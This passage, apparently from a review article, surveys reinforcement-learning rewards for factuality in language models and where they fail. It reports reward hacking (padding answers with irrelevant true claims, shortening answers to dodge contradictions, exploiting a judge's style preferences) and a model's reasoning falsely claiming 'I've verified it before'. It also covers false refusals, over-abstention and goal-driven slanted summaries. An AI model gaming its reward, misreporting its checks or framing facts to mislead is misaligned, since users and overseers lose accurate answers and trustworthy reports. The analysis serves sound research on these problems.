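| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and preference | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
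| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training on precision alone cut unsupported claims by more than half, but GPT-4o usually chose the base model's answers over the trained model's. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures, but GPT-4o chose the resulting answers even less often. When Chen and colleagues read these answers, they found a larger number of general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

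In an extreme case from an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that specific details about his work were "not readily available". It then offered information on immigration law instead and gave a long list of correct facts about it. Each fact raised the reward, because neither precision nor detail depends on the question.

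In the table, Chen and colleagues' precision-only model made more supported claims than the base model, and far more than the 17.5 it made before reinforcement learning began. Many researchers expected a precision reward to shorten answers, and Chen and colleagues themselves write that a model trained only for factuality learns to give much shorter ones. The extra 1 in the denominator may partly explain why the table doesn't show this shortening. It was added to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives an answer with a single correct claim a reward of only 0.5, while one with 50 correct claims gets 0.98. Padding also raises the reward, since ten true but irrelevant claims would take the short answer above from 0.82 to 0.90.

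Of the changes that the summarization record suggested, the clearest was the appearance of irrelevant true statements. The preference term largely fixed this problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points, and it couldn't fully offset a large detail term. Chen and colleagues report the model with λ = 0, which has no detail term, as their main result.

They also trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in precision but had similar lengths. It reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues credit both the reward and freshly sampled answers for the difference. The ablation suggests the reward mattered more. Switching from DPO to GRPO with precision alone raised the win rate by 5.7 points, and adding the preference term raised it another 10.9.

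### An answer about a hospital

In one printed example, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the base model generated a long list of specific statements, many of them false, including that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. It also described the emergency department as one of the busiest in the country, "with over 170,000 visits annually". The trained model described it as one of the busiest in New York City and gave no number.

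The trained answer is better for leaving out an invented number, but it also gives the address twice and pads the hospital's history with lines like one about "significant transformations" over the years. It reads like the vaguer writing that an entailment reward is likely to encourage, though one example can't show how common such writing was.

In the reasoning before its answer, the model misreported its own checking. After giving the address, it wrote, "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before." It had no search tool and had verified nothing. The factuality terms score only the final answer, so they did not penalize this false statement.

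### How far to trust the gains

Because of the cost, Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers. They measured the final results with the original VeriScore, which uses a different claim extractor and judge from those used in training. The policy is therefore less likely to have merely learned the quirks of one model. But both versions extract claims by the same rules, search with Google and treat missing evidence as a lack of support. A policy that learned to choose easily searchable facts, or to spread one fact over several claims, would probably score higher on both.

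The comparisons by GPT-4o are more independent, and they exposed the irrelevant material. But they measure general preference, so they may miss factual errors that GPT-4o doesn't recognize. A score built from separate verdicts on each claim also can't detect true claims arranged to mislead.

In Tian and colleagues' human check, most of the gain in FActScore was real, which gives some reason for optimism. However, their policies trained on fixed pairs, so they had less opportunity to exploit the metric. Having people check a few hundred of Chen and colleagues' answers would cost roughly $4 per answer at the rate Min and colleagues paid, and the total would be small compared with the cost of the training hardware.

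### A checklist instead of a search

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved the search for evidence to before training. The method, KLCF, samples eight answers to each question from the base model, extracts their claims and checks them against Wikipedia. It then removes duplicates and unimportant items and keeps the remaining supported claims as the question's checklist, which averages about 11 items for a 14-billion-parameter model. KLCF also uses the supported and refuted claims to train a "truthfulness model", which estimates whether a claim is true from the knowledge stored in its weights.

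During training, a small judge model compares each new answer with the checklist. If the answer agrees with six of 11 items, contradicts one and omits four, its checklist recall is 6/11, or 0.55, and its checklist precision is 6/7, or 0.86. The truthfulness model scores every claim in the answer, including those outside the checklist, and KLCF averages these scores. The reward combines recall, precision and the average truthfulness score with smaller terms for general quality, length and format. A list of facts about immigration law would barely raise recall on a question about Leon Wildes, because few of them would be on the checklist for that question.

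Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different rewards. The first two columns of results come from LongWiki, a benchmark of long answers based on Wikipedia, where full recall requires 32 supported claims. The last shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the answers to the base model's on LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers:

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Comparisons won (%) |
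|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| FActScore | 0.532 | 0.473 | 54.7 |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness model only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8 |
| Checklist and truthfulness model | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6 |

Answers did lose information here, as expected. Training on FActScore reduced recall on LongWiki, and training on the truthfulness model alone reduced it much further. The checklist prevented this loss but did not improve precision by itself. The win rates are high partly because the judge, GPT-4.1, was instructed to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness.

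A simpler remedy did nearly as well. In a second set of experiments, which started from a fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues added a bonus for the number of claims to the FActScore reward. These are the resulting F1 scores on three benchmarks:

| Reward | LongWiki | LongFact | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.184 |
| FActScore and number of claims | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.247 |
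| KLCF | 0.651 | 0.692 | 0.242 |

Most of KLCF's advantage over plain FActScore thus seems to come from rewarding coverage at all, and less from how it defines coverage. KLCF's clearest practical benefit is speed. Computing its rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore, although KLCF first needed about 20 hours of preparation, which later runs can reuse.

The checklist can only contain facts that appeared in the eight sampled answers, so a correct fact that the base model rarely mentions adds nothing to the recall reward. The truthfulness model was correct about 83% of the time on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims. Its labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which also judged the final answers on all the benchmarks, and no people checked the results.

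Li and colleagues say they want a model to express honestly what it has already learned, but KLCF rewards only the part of that knowledge that Wikipedia confirms. If the base model firmly believes something that Wikipedia refutes, the claim becomes a negative example for the truthfulness model. The reward therefore measures accuracy rather than whether the model believes its own statements.

Tian and colleagues had tried a score that needs no outside evidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a language model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers. Training on this score cut incorrect claims in Llama-2's biographies from 5.2 to 2.1, with a small loss of correct ones. The score doesn't depend on whether the claim matches the most common answer, so it doesn't measure whether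 the model believes the claim. If a biography called Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and the model answered "cello" all 20 times, the false claim would get the highest possible score.

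## Penalising contradictions and allowing "I don't know"

When a judge looks up a claim, it may find evidence for it, evidence against it, or neither. VeriScore treats the last two results alike, although the evidence contradicted very few of the unsupported claims in Song and colleagues' sample. A reward can instead penalize only contradictions, but it would have left more than 97% of that sample unpenalized.

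Suppose a model writes 70 true claims and 30 false ones. A search supports 50 of the true claims, contradicts 12 of the false ones and settles nothing about the rest. With these invented numbers, the two rules give:

| Rule | True claims penalized | False claims penalized | False claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim needs support | 20 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| Only contradictions count | 0 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 18 |

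The rules differ most on obscure subjects, where searches rarely confirm or refute a claim. A policy that needs support for every claim learns to leave out obscure facts, even those it reliably gets right. A policy penalised only for contradictions can invent a minor poet's birthplace with little risk of a penalty. If the retrieved pages are irrelevant, every claim fails under the first rule and passes under the second.

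### One verdict on the whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) penalise only contradictions, using what they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR). For training, they took real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and had GPT-4.1 select those whose answers contain checkable facts. They ran a Google search on each existing answer, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped prompts with fewer than three.

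During training, a keyword-based retriever picks the eight saved 512-token passages that best match the policy's new answer. Qwen3-32B then reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages in a single pass. The reward is 0 if the model finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. Skipping claim extraction makes this reward two to four times as fast to compute as a VeriScore reward.

The actual rule is less strict than the abstract's description of a reward for answers that are "entirely factually correct", because the judge is also told to give a 1 to information that the passages don't mention. The saved pages come from a search on an older answer, so they may contain little about anything new in the policy's answer.

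An answer with a single detected error loses the whole reward. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, an answer with ten claims would pass 60% of the time, and one with thirty claims only 21%. We should therefore expect this reward to shorten answers.

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and compared the result with other methods. The long-form column gives the average share of unsupported claims on two benchmarks, and the short-form column the average share of wrong answers on two others. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model prefers the answers to those of a reference model:

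| Training | Long-form hallucination (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The long-form result is better evidence than it may seem, because the test counts every claim that the retrieved evidence doesn't support, including neutral claims that the training reward would not have penalised. Inventions of that kind could have survived training, but most of them disappeared. One likely reason is that GRPO gives the whole answer a single advantage, so when the judge flags one invention, the others in the same answer become less likely too.

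The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Dropping claims at random would have left only about four correct ones. In Pham and colleagues' work, training with an entailment reward made answers lose useful content, whereas here almost all the lost claims were unsupported. The shorter biographies were still far from reliable, with about five unsupported claims each.

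The comparison with VeriScore is less clear. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training whenever a checkpoint fell more than 10% on any general benchmark, and they report scores on those same benchmarks, so the stopping rule partly explains the steady AlpacaEval score. The VeriScore run ended after about 1,000 steps, while the others typically ran for 2,000. The VeriScore reward was the share of supported claims, apparently without the preference term that kept answers useful in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, it lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 3.3 points, compared with 12.5 on the 8B model.

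For the short-form tests, the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" when unsure. The published rates imply the following results on PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
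| GPQA, before training | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

On PopQA, the model gave about 2 fewer correct answers and 44 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. On GPQA, it gave about 5 fewer correct answers and 22 fewer wrong ones. The model could still produce the answers, because its accuracy barely changed when the prompt required a guess (from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA).

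### Why the policy still answers

This selective behaviour is surprising, because the reward gives the model no incentive to answer. "I don't know" contradicts no document, so it always earns 1. If the judge catches every error, an answer that is right with probability p earns p on average. Abstaining earns more even at 99% confidence, so a policy that abstained on every question would get a perfect score.

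The KL penalty is what keeps the policy answering. For one prompt, the objective is to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to one and maximize

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))]

where π_ref is the reference model. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must not change the total, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every answer:

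r(y) − β · log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) − β = constant

Solving for π(y) gives the best possible policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A correct answer and "I don't know" both have a reward of 1, so both reference probabilities grow by the same factor, exp(1/β) ÷ Z. Their ratio stays exactly as it was in the reference model:

π*(correct) ÷ π*("I don't know") = π_ref(correct) ÷ π_ref("I don't know")

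Wrong answers have a reward of 0 and lack the factor exp(1/β). When β is 0.001, as in the Qwen3-8B run, that factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, so wrong answers practically vanish. Here are three training questions with invented starting probabilities, in per cent:

| Question | Correct / wrong / "I don't know", reference | Correct / wrong / "I don't know", best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Well known to the model | 90 / 9 / 1 | 98.9 / 0 / 1.1 |
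| Partly known | 30 / 65 / 5 | 85.7 / 0 / 14.3 |
| Unknown | 0 / 95 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Abstention becomes common on the unknown question and stays rare on the well-known one, although the ratio of correct answers to abstentions does not change for any question. The result also requires the reference model to abstain sometimes, because the formula leaves the probability of abstaining at zero if it starts there.

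A real run only approximates this formula, since GRPO rescales the rewards and training stops before it reaches the optimum. More importantly, the formula applies only to prompts in the training set. On the partly known question, training can raise the share of correct answers from 30% to 86% because the reward depends on which answers pass. On a new question, the model gets no such feedback and must rely on a general habit it has learned. Chen, Asai and colleagues suggest that the easiest habit to learn is to answer when confident and abstain otherwise. Their test results fit this explanation, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

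The habit of abstaining could also spread beyond the kind of question used in training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from supervised training, where the target answer was "I don't know" for every question that a model had failed in 256 attempts. The training questions tested factual knowledge, but the model then abstained on 91.3% of a set of school maths problems. It had solved 83.0% of that set before training.

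Binary RAR has no way to correct such overreach. If every sampled response in a group is either correct or an abstention, all of them earn 1 and every advantage is zero. Only the KL penalty then discourages the policy from abstaining on questions it could answer.

### Do binary rewards resist hacking?

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a binary reward "inherently resists reward hacking" because it gives no partial credit for changes in style, but their experiments support a narrower claim.

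With β at 0.001, a policy in one of these experiments learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The paper doesn't name the model in this test, but the main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without such a collapse and the Qwen3-4B run used 0.003, so the failure probably occurred in the 4B model. Developers may have to find a safe value for each model by trial and error.

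The formula for the best policy shows that the reward favours short answers at both settings of β. Suppose the reference model writes long answers 95% of the time and short answers 5% of the time, and that 5% of the long answers and 90% of the short ones pass. Short answers make up 49% of those that pass, so their share of the output would rise from 5% to about half. The formula doesn't explain why tripling β helped, because e³³³ removes failing answers about as completely as e¹⁰⁰⁰. The larger penalty presumably helped by keeping the policy further from this optimum.

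Three variants of the reward also failed:

| Variant | Reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Binary VeriScore | 1 if at least about half the claims are supported, otherwise 0 | Remained sensitive to style, and general quality fell |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | Share of claims that no document contradicts | The policy wrote correct but less relevant statements |
| Rating-based RAR | A grade from 0 to 10 by the same judge | The policy exploited the judge's taste for certain styles |

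The first variant is binary and the second penalizes only contradictions, so neither feature is enough to prevent hacking. Binary RAR differs in combining both with a verdict on the whole answer. Under binary VeriScore, an answer with four supported claims out of ten fails, but adding two trivial truths brings it to six out of twelve, exactly the threshold. Under binary RAR, adding true sentences shouldn't rescue an answer that contains a detected contradiction. Like scoring a summary by its lowest-scoring sentence, this removes the gain from padding but increases the gain from deletion.

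Even the protection against padding may have a gap, because the retriever uses the whole answer to choose its eight passages. If a long answer contains one false claim, the retriever might return passages about only its other claims. The paper doesn't test whether a policy can hide errors this way.

### Ranking a correct answer above abstention

Wei and colleagues changed the reward itself, giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A judge compares each response with a reference answer, so the method suits short factual questions better than biographies.

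An answer with a probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p is above 50%. Binary RAR fits on the same scale if we stretch its rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1, which makes abstaining worth +1. At the other extreme, an ordinary accuracy reward gives −1 for anything except a correct answer. This is the better choice under each reward:

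| Chance of being right | Expected reward for answering | Accuracy reward (abstaining earns −1) | TruthRL (0) | Binary RAR, rescaled (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |
| 40% | −0.2 | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |
| 60% | 0.2 | Answer | Answer | Abstain |
| 90% | 0.8 | Answer | Answer | Abstain |

GRPO turns this threshold into a comparison between samples. If eight samples include two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.25, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. With four correct answers, two abstentions and two wrong answers, the mean is +0.25 and the abstentions become less likely. Abstention therefore becomes more likely whenever wrong samples outnumber correct ones. Training needs no separate estimate of the policy's confidence, because the policy's own samples show how often it is right.

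Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, with retrieved documents in the prompt, and varied the reward for abstaining. In general, a reward of a for abstaining makes answering worthwhile when p exceeds (1 + a) ÷ 2. The results on CRAG's test questions were:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
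| Untrained model | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The policy followed the incentives fairly closely. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 replaced 9.7 answers per 100 questions with abstentions. About 6.1 of these answers (63%) would have been correct, which is between the thresholds of 50% and 75%. Of the answers lost when the reward rose from −1 to −0.5, 17% would have been correct, also within the predicted range. For the increase from −0.5 to 0, the figure was 13%, below the expected 25% to 50%. These are net changes between single runs, so the agreement is rough at best.

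Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but their main score, correct answers minus wrong ones, also values an abstention at 0. On that score, the policy trained with the neutral reward gets 37.2 and the one trained with a reward of 0.5 gets 34.7. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the policy trained with 0.5 would lead by 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it would be different for a medical service than for a pub quiz.

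The number of correct answers lost also depends on the model and the task. Without retrieved documents, TruthRL cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9% on average across four benchmarks, but it also cut correct answers from 22.7% to 18.6%. On the hardest of the four, where questions require several steps, correct answers fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

Wei and colleagues tried a more elaborate reward that gave +1 for abstaining on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered the main score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They suspect that the list of these questions became outdated as the model improved.

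### When the documents lack the answer

In applications that answer from supplied documents, "I don't know" can mean that the documents don't contain the answer. Refusing may then be right even if the model could answer correctly without them. Judging refusals this way tests groundedness, whereas TruthRL rewards factual accuracy.

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ground-GRPO, which trains a model in two stages. The first stage uses 300 answerable questions. The model earns 0.5 for a statement that contains a correct answer, and an NLI model adds 0.5 if the cited documents support the statement or subtracts 0.5 if they don't. The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable from the documents. Attempting an answerable question earns an extra 0.5, while refusing an unanswerable one earns up to 1, depending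 on how closely the wording matches a standard refusal. Refusing an answerable question or answering an unanswerable one earns none of these rewards.

The threshold for answering follows from these amounts. Let q be the chance that the documents contain the answer, and s the average reward for answers and citations when they do. Answering earns q(0.5 + s) and refusing earns about 1 − q, so answering pays when

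q > 1 ÷ (1.5 + s)

A model that expects to get nothing right (s = 0) should refuse unless it is at least 67% sure that the documents suffice. A model that expects to produce a correct, well-cited statement (s = 1) should answer if it is more than 40% sure. A weak model will therefore refuse more often than a strong one, even if both judge the documents equally well.

The trained models both answered questions they should have refused and refused questions they should have answered. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B answered between 1% and 4% of the questions before training and 100% afterwards, even though 793 of the 1,000 ELI5 questions couldn't be answered from the documents. The first stage of training contains no unanswerable questions, so it may have eliminated refusals. If none of the eight samples for an unanswerable question is a refusal, none earns the refusal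 reward, and the second stage can't teach the model to refuse.

Ground-GRPO made Gemma-2-9B too cautious. About 64% of the questions in ASQA, another of the test sets, were answerable. After supervised and preference training, Gemma answered 62% of all ASQA questions, close to the ideal share, but Ground-GRPO then lowered this to 47%.

Models that reasoned before answering usually balanced answering and refusing better. On questions from a dataset not used in training, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B answered 99.4% after the first stage alone and 52.7% after both stages. Its F1 score for distinguishing questions it should answer from those it should refuse rose from 25.9 to 60.9. But Sim and colleagues found cases where a model located enough evidence while reasoning, then claimed in its final answer that the documents contained nothing relevant. Such a refusal is false, even though it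 doesn't contradict anything the documents say about the subject of the question.

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the model for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient, separately from its answer. The model must either quote the supporting evidence and answer from it, or declare the evidence insufficient. In the second case, it may still answer from its own knowledge, with a warning. A valid format earns 0.5, and the right choice between these two options earns another 1. Only a model that correctly chooses to answer from the evidence can earn more, based on how closely its quotation and answer match the references. The reward doesn't count answers from the model's own knowledge, so it doesn't encourage guessing.

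To create unanswerable questions that aren't too easy to spot, Zhao and colleagues took passages found by several different search methods and replaced the ones containing the answer with distractors. Half of each training set was answerable. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, the results were:

| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly (%) | Unanswerable questions recognized (%) |
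|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 78.8 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-chat, prompted | 69.3 | 72.1 |
| TrustAlign-8B | 9.7 | 97.6 |
| ARENA-8B | 69.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 |

TrustAlign-8B refused nearly every question. ARENA-8B almost never refused, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a reward that doesn't account for missing evidence. A test set of only answerable questions would have made ARENA look nearly as good as GRACE. Prompting alone brought DeepSeek-chat, a general-purpose model, within five points of GRACE on both measures.

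GRACE was less successful with Llama-3.1-8B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, correct answers rose from 27.4% to 88.9%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognized fell from 89.2% to 44.6%. Zhao and colleagues say that balancing the data prevents the policy from always choosing the same path, but their evidence is weak. Without balancing, Qwen3-4B's balanced accuracy was slightly higher with the search method used in the test (79.7% against 78.9%) and lower with an unfamiliar one (76.2% against 79.0%). Each figure comes from a single run.

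### Leaving out individual claims

Refusing outright makes less sense for a biography, because a model may have high confidence in the person's profession and low confidence only in the birthplace. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used five long-answer benchmarks to test models trained to abstain. Qwen3-8B's average VeriScore, which combines precision with recall, fell from 65.6 to 30.2.

The paper's own method, calibration-aware generation, lets a model leave out individual claims. The model first reasons as usual. VeriScore then checks each reasoning step, and a step counts as reliable if a large enough share of its claims have support. GPT-5 rewrites the original answer to keep only what the reliable steps support. The model then learns from the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer through supervised training, with no reward. After training, it labels its own steps and uses those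 labels to write its answer, without a search.

The cut-off for "reliable" follows the same logic as the reward in TruthRL. If a correct claim is worth u₁, a wrong claim costs u₂ and an omitted claim counts for nothing, the model should include a claim when its probability of being correct is at least

u₂ ÷ (u₁ + u₂)

The cut-off is 50% if a wrong claim does as much harm as a correct one does good, and 75% if it does three times as much harm. In tests, cut-offs of 40% to 50% gave the best VeriScores. A 40% cut-off implies that a wrong claim does only two-thirds as much harm as a correct one does good, which may be too lenient for medical advice.

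The same paper retrained five models with the VeriScore reward and with binary RAR. Each cell gives average precision and then average recall, in per cent:

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 75.0 | 55.5 / 73.4 | 54.9 / 73.2 | 64.1 / 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 79.4 | 60.3 / 78.0 | 62.7 / 76.2 | 70.8 / 73.1 |
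| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 79.9 | 64.9 / 81.1 | 63.8 / 80.7 | 72.5 / 78.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 / 63.2 | 54.4 / 73.5 | 54.6 / 74.8 | 65.3 / 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 / 67.7 | 63.0 / 80.6 | 62.6 / 81.0 | 70.4 / 79.0 |

Neither reward raised precision by more than 2.5 points, and both lowered it for the smallest Llama model. Llama-3.1-8B's combined score rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward, but almost all of that gain came from writing more supported claims rather than from greater accuracy.

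These results conflict with the original ones. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiment, binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%. In the rerun, precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two papers measured precision with different judges and search methods, but that alone is unlikely to explain why one found a gain of 30 points and the other a small loss. The rerun may have trained for less time or with a stronger KL penalty, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Until someone repeats the original experiment with the same settings, the only evidence for the large reduction in hallucination is one group's experiments on two models.

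Calibration-aware training raised precision by 7 to 11 points for every model. For the three Qwen models, the full method also made answers 56% to 63% shorter, and recall fell at every size after the training shown in the table. The comparison favoured calibration-aware training, though, because VeriScore provided both the training labels and the final measure, and GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and ran the final evaluation. The labels also bring back the problem with neutral claims, because when VeriScore's search is inconclusive, the model learns to call some of its correct knowledge unreliable and leave it out.

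## Why a supported answer can still be dishonest

An entailment reward compares an answer with evidence. Honesty also depends on what the speaker believes and what they want others to believe, which the evidence doesn't show. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information to create or maintain a belief "that the LLM itself considers false". Applying that definition requires information about the model as well as its sources.

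Suppose a saver gives a model the factsheet of an investment fund and asks about the fund. Here are four possible answers (the fund is invented):

| Case | Answer | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| A false source supports the answer | "The annual fee is 0.2%." | The factsheet has a misprint, and the fee is 2%. |
| True but unsupported | "The manager also runs a pension fund." | This is correct, but the factsheet doesn't mention it. |
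| Supported but not believed | "The fund is low-risk." | The factsheet calls it low-risk, but the model calls it high-risk when a user asks plainly. |
| Supported but misleading | "The fund gained 30% in 2024." | The factsheet also reports a loss of 40% in 2025. |

Of the four answers, a perfect entailment judge would flag only the statement about the pension fund, which is the only one that is both true and harmless.

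A judge that searched beyond the factsheet could find the correct fee and confirm the pension fund. (A judge that relies on its own knowledge over the source sometimes does this unintentionally.) But the search would show only that the stated fee is wrong, and if the model believed the factsheet, it made an honest mistake.

A search might also find evidence that the fund is risky, but not that the model thought so. Showing what the model thought requires evidence about the model itself, such as the plain answers that MASK uses to establish what a model believes. The same problem arises when a model abstains, because "I don't know" doesn't contradict any document even when the model does know.

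A judge given the whole factsheet could detect that the misleading answer omits the loss, but it couldn't distinguish a deliberate omission from a poor summary. One test is whether the model omits the loss only when prompted to promote the fund.

An entailment reward can discourage honesty. A candid model might answer, "The factsheet calls the fund low-risk, but I doubt that." Nothing in the factsheet supports the doubt, so a strict judge would score this answer below one that just says the fund is low-risk.

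### True events in a false order

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) divides deception into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", in which true statements mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. Judges that check one claim at a time are suited to catching fabrication. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests such judges on distortion with a benchmark named MontageLie. In one of its stories, Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The altered version keeps the same events but puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence and the blame shifts onto Amy.

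The benchmark uses summaries of 1,303 television scripts and literary texts. GPT-4o-mini listed the events of each summary in chronological order, and an algorithm shuffled the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary one event at a time, with instructions to present each event as happening after the previous ones.

Zheng and colleagues measure the shuffling by the share of event pairs that end up in the wrong order. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events puts 10% of the pairs in the wrong order, which falls into the subtlest of the four difficulty levels. At the easiest level, the share is 80% to 90%. People checked 200 altered summaries and found that almost all had a changed meaning while the events themselves remained intact.

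These are the ROC-AUC scores for telling correct summaries from altered ones, in per cent, where guessing gives 50%:

| Judge | What it compares with the source | Easiest level | Subtlest level | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| SUMMAC, maximum and mean | Sentences | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| SUMMAC, learned | Sentences | 56.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
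| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole summary | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | Claims and their order | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore gave high scores to both correct and altered summaries, because splitting a text into separate claims loses their order. GPT-4o-mini did nearly 14 points better when it judged each summary whole, but still did poorly. The test included no stronger judge, so the leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

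DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own remedy. It separates claims about events from claims that describe lasting features, and multiplies the event score by a measure of order:

score = α · E · O + (1 − α) · D

Here α is the share of all claims that concern events, E and D are the shares of event claims and descriptive claims that the source supports, and O is the share of event pairs in the right order. A summary with eight event claims and two descriptive ones, all supported, has a factual precision of 100% whatever order the events are in. Its DoveScore is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2, or 0.32, if 85% of the event pairs are reversed, and 0.92 if 10% are. A single swap can turn cause into effect, as in Amy's story, but it barely lowers the score, which may be why DoveScore does no better than a whole-summary judge at the subtlest level.

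Still, a better judge could catch these lies, because a false order of events contradicts the source. An answer can also mislead when everything in it is accurate, including the order of events.

### The same facts with a sales target

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations the same six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. One system message was a request for plain decision support. The other gave the model an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment or uptake of a financial product, without telling it to mislead anyone. The benchmark has 160 such scenarios.

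The models included almost all of the unfavourable facts, 99.6% under the neutral prompt and 98.5% when they had a goal. But with a goal, they put the favourable fact before the unfavourable one in about 11 percentage points more of the pairs, on average. Their wording also became more favourable to the goal. A judge rated each mention of a fact as +1 if its phrasing favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal, and the average rose by 0.20. An example of favourable phrasing is describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

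An entailment judge would accept either version of that phrase. A reward based on the share of supported sentences would score the neutral and slanted summaries about the same, so any other part of the reward that favoured persuasive writing would determine which became more likely. Giannouris and colleagues didn't train any models, so this is a prediction.

Listing benefits first isn't a lie, and Giannouris and colleagues make no claim about what the models believed, but their comparison gives some evidence about purpose. The user's message and the facts stayed the same, so the slant must come from the system message. In the neutral condition, that message also told the model to use only the facts provided. The effect was close to zero for most models in legal scenarios and strongest in media, workplace and financial ones, where readers would expect a sales pitch.

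### Citations attached afterwards

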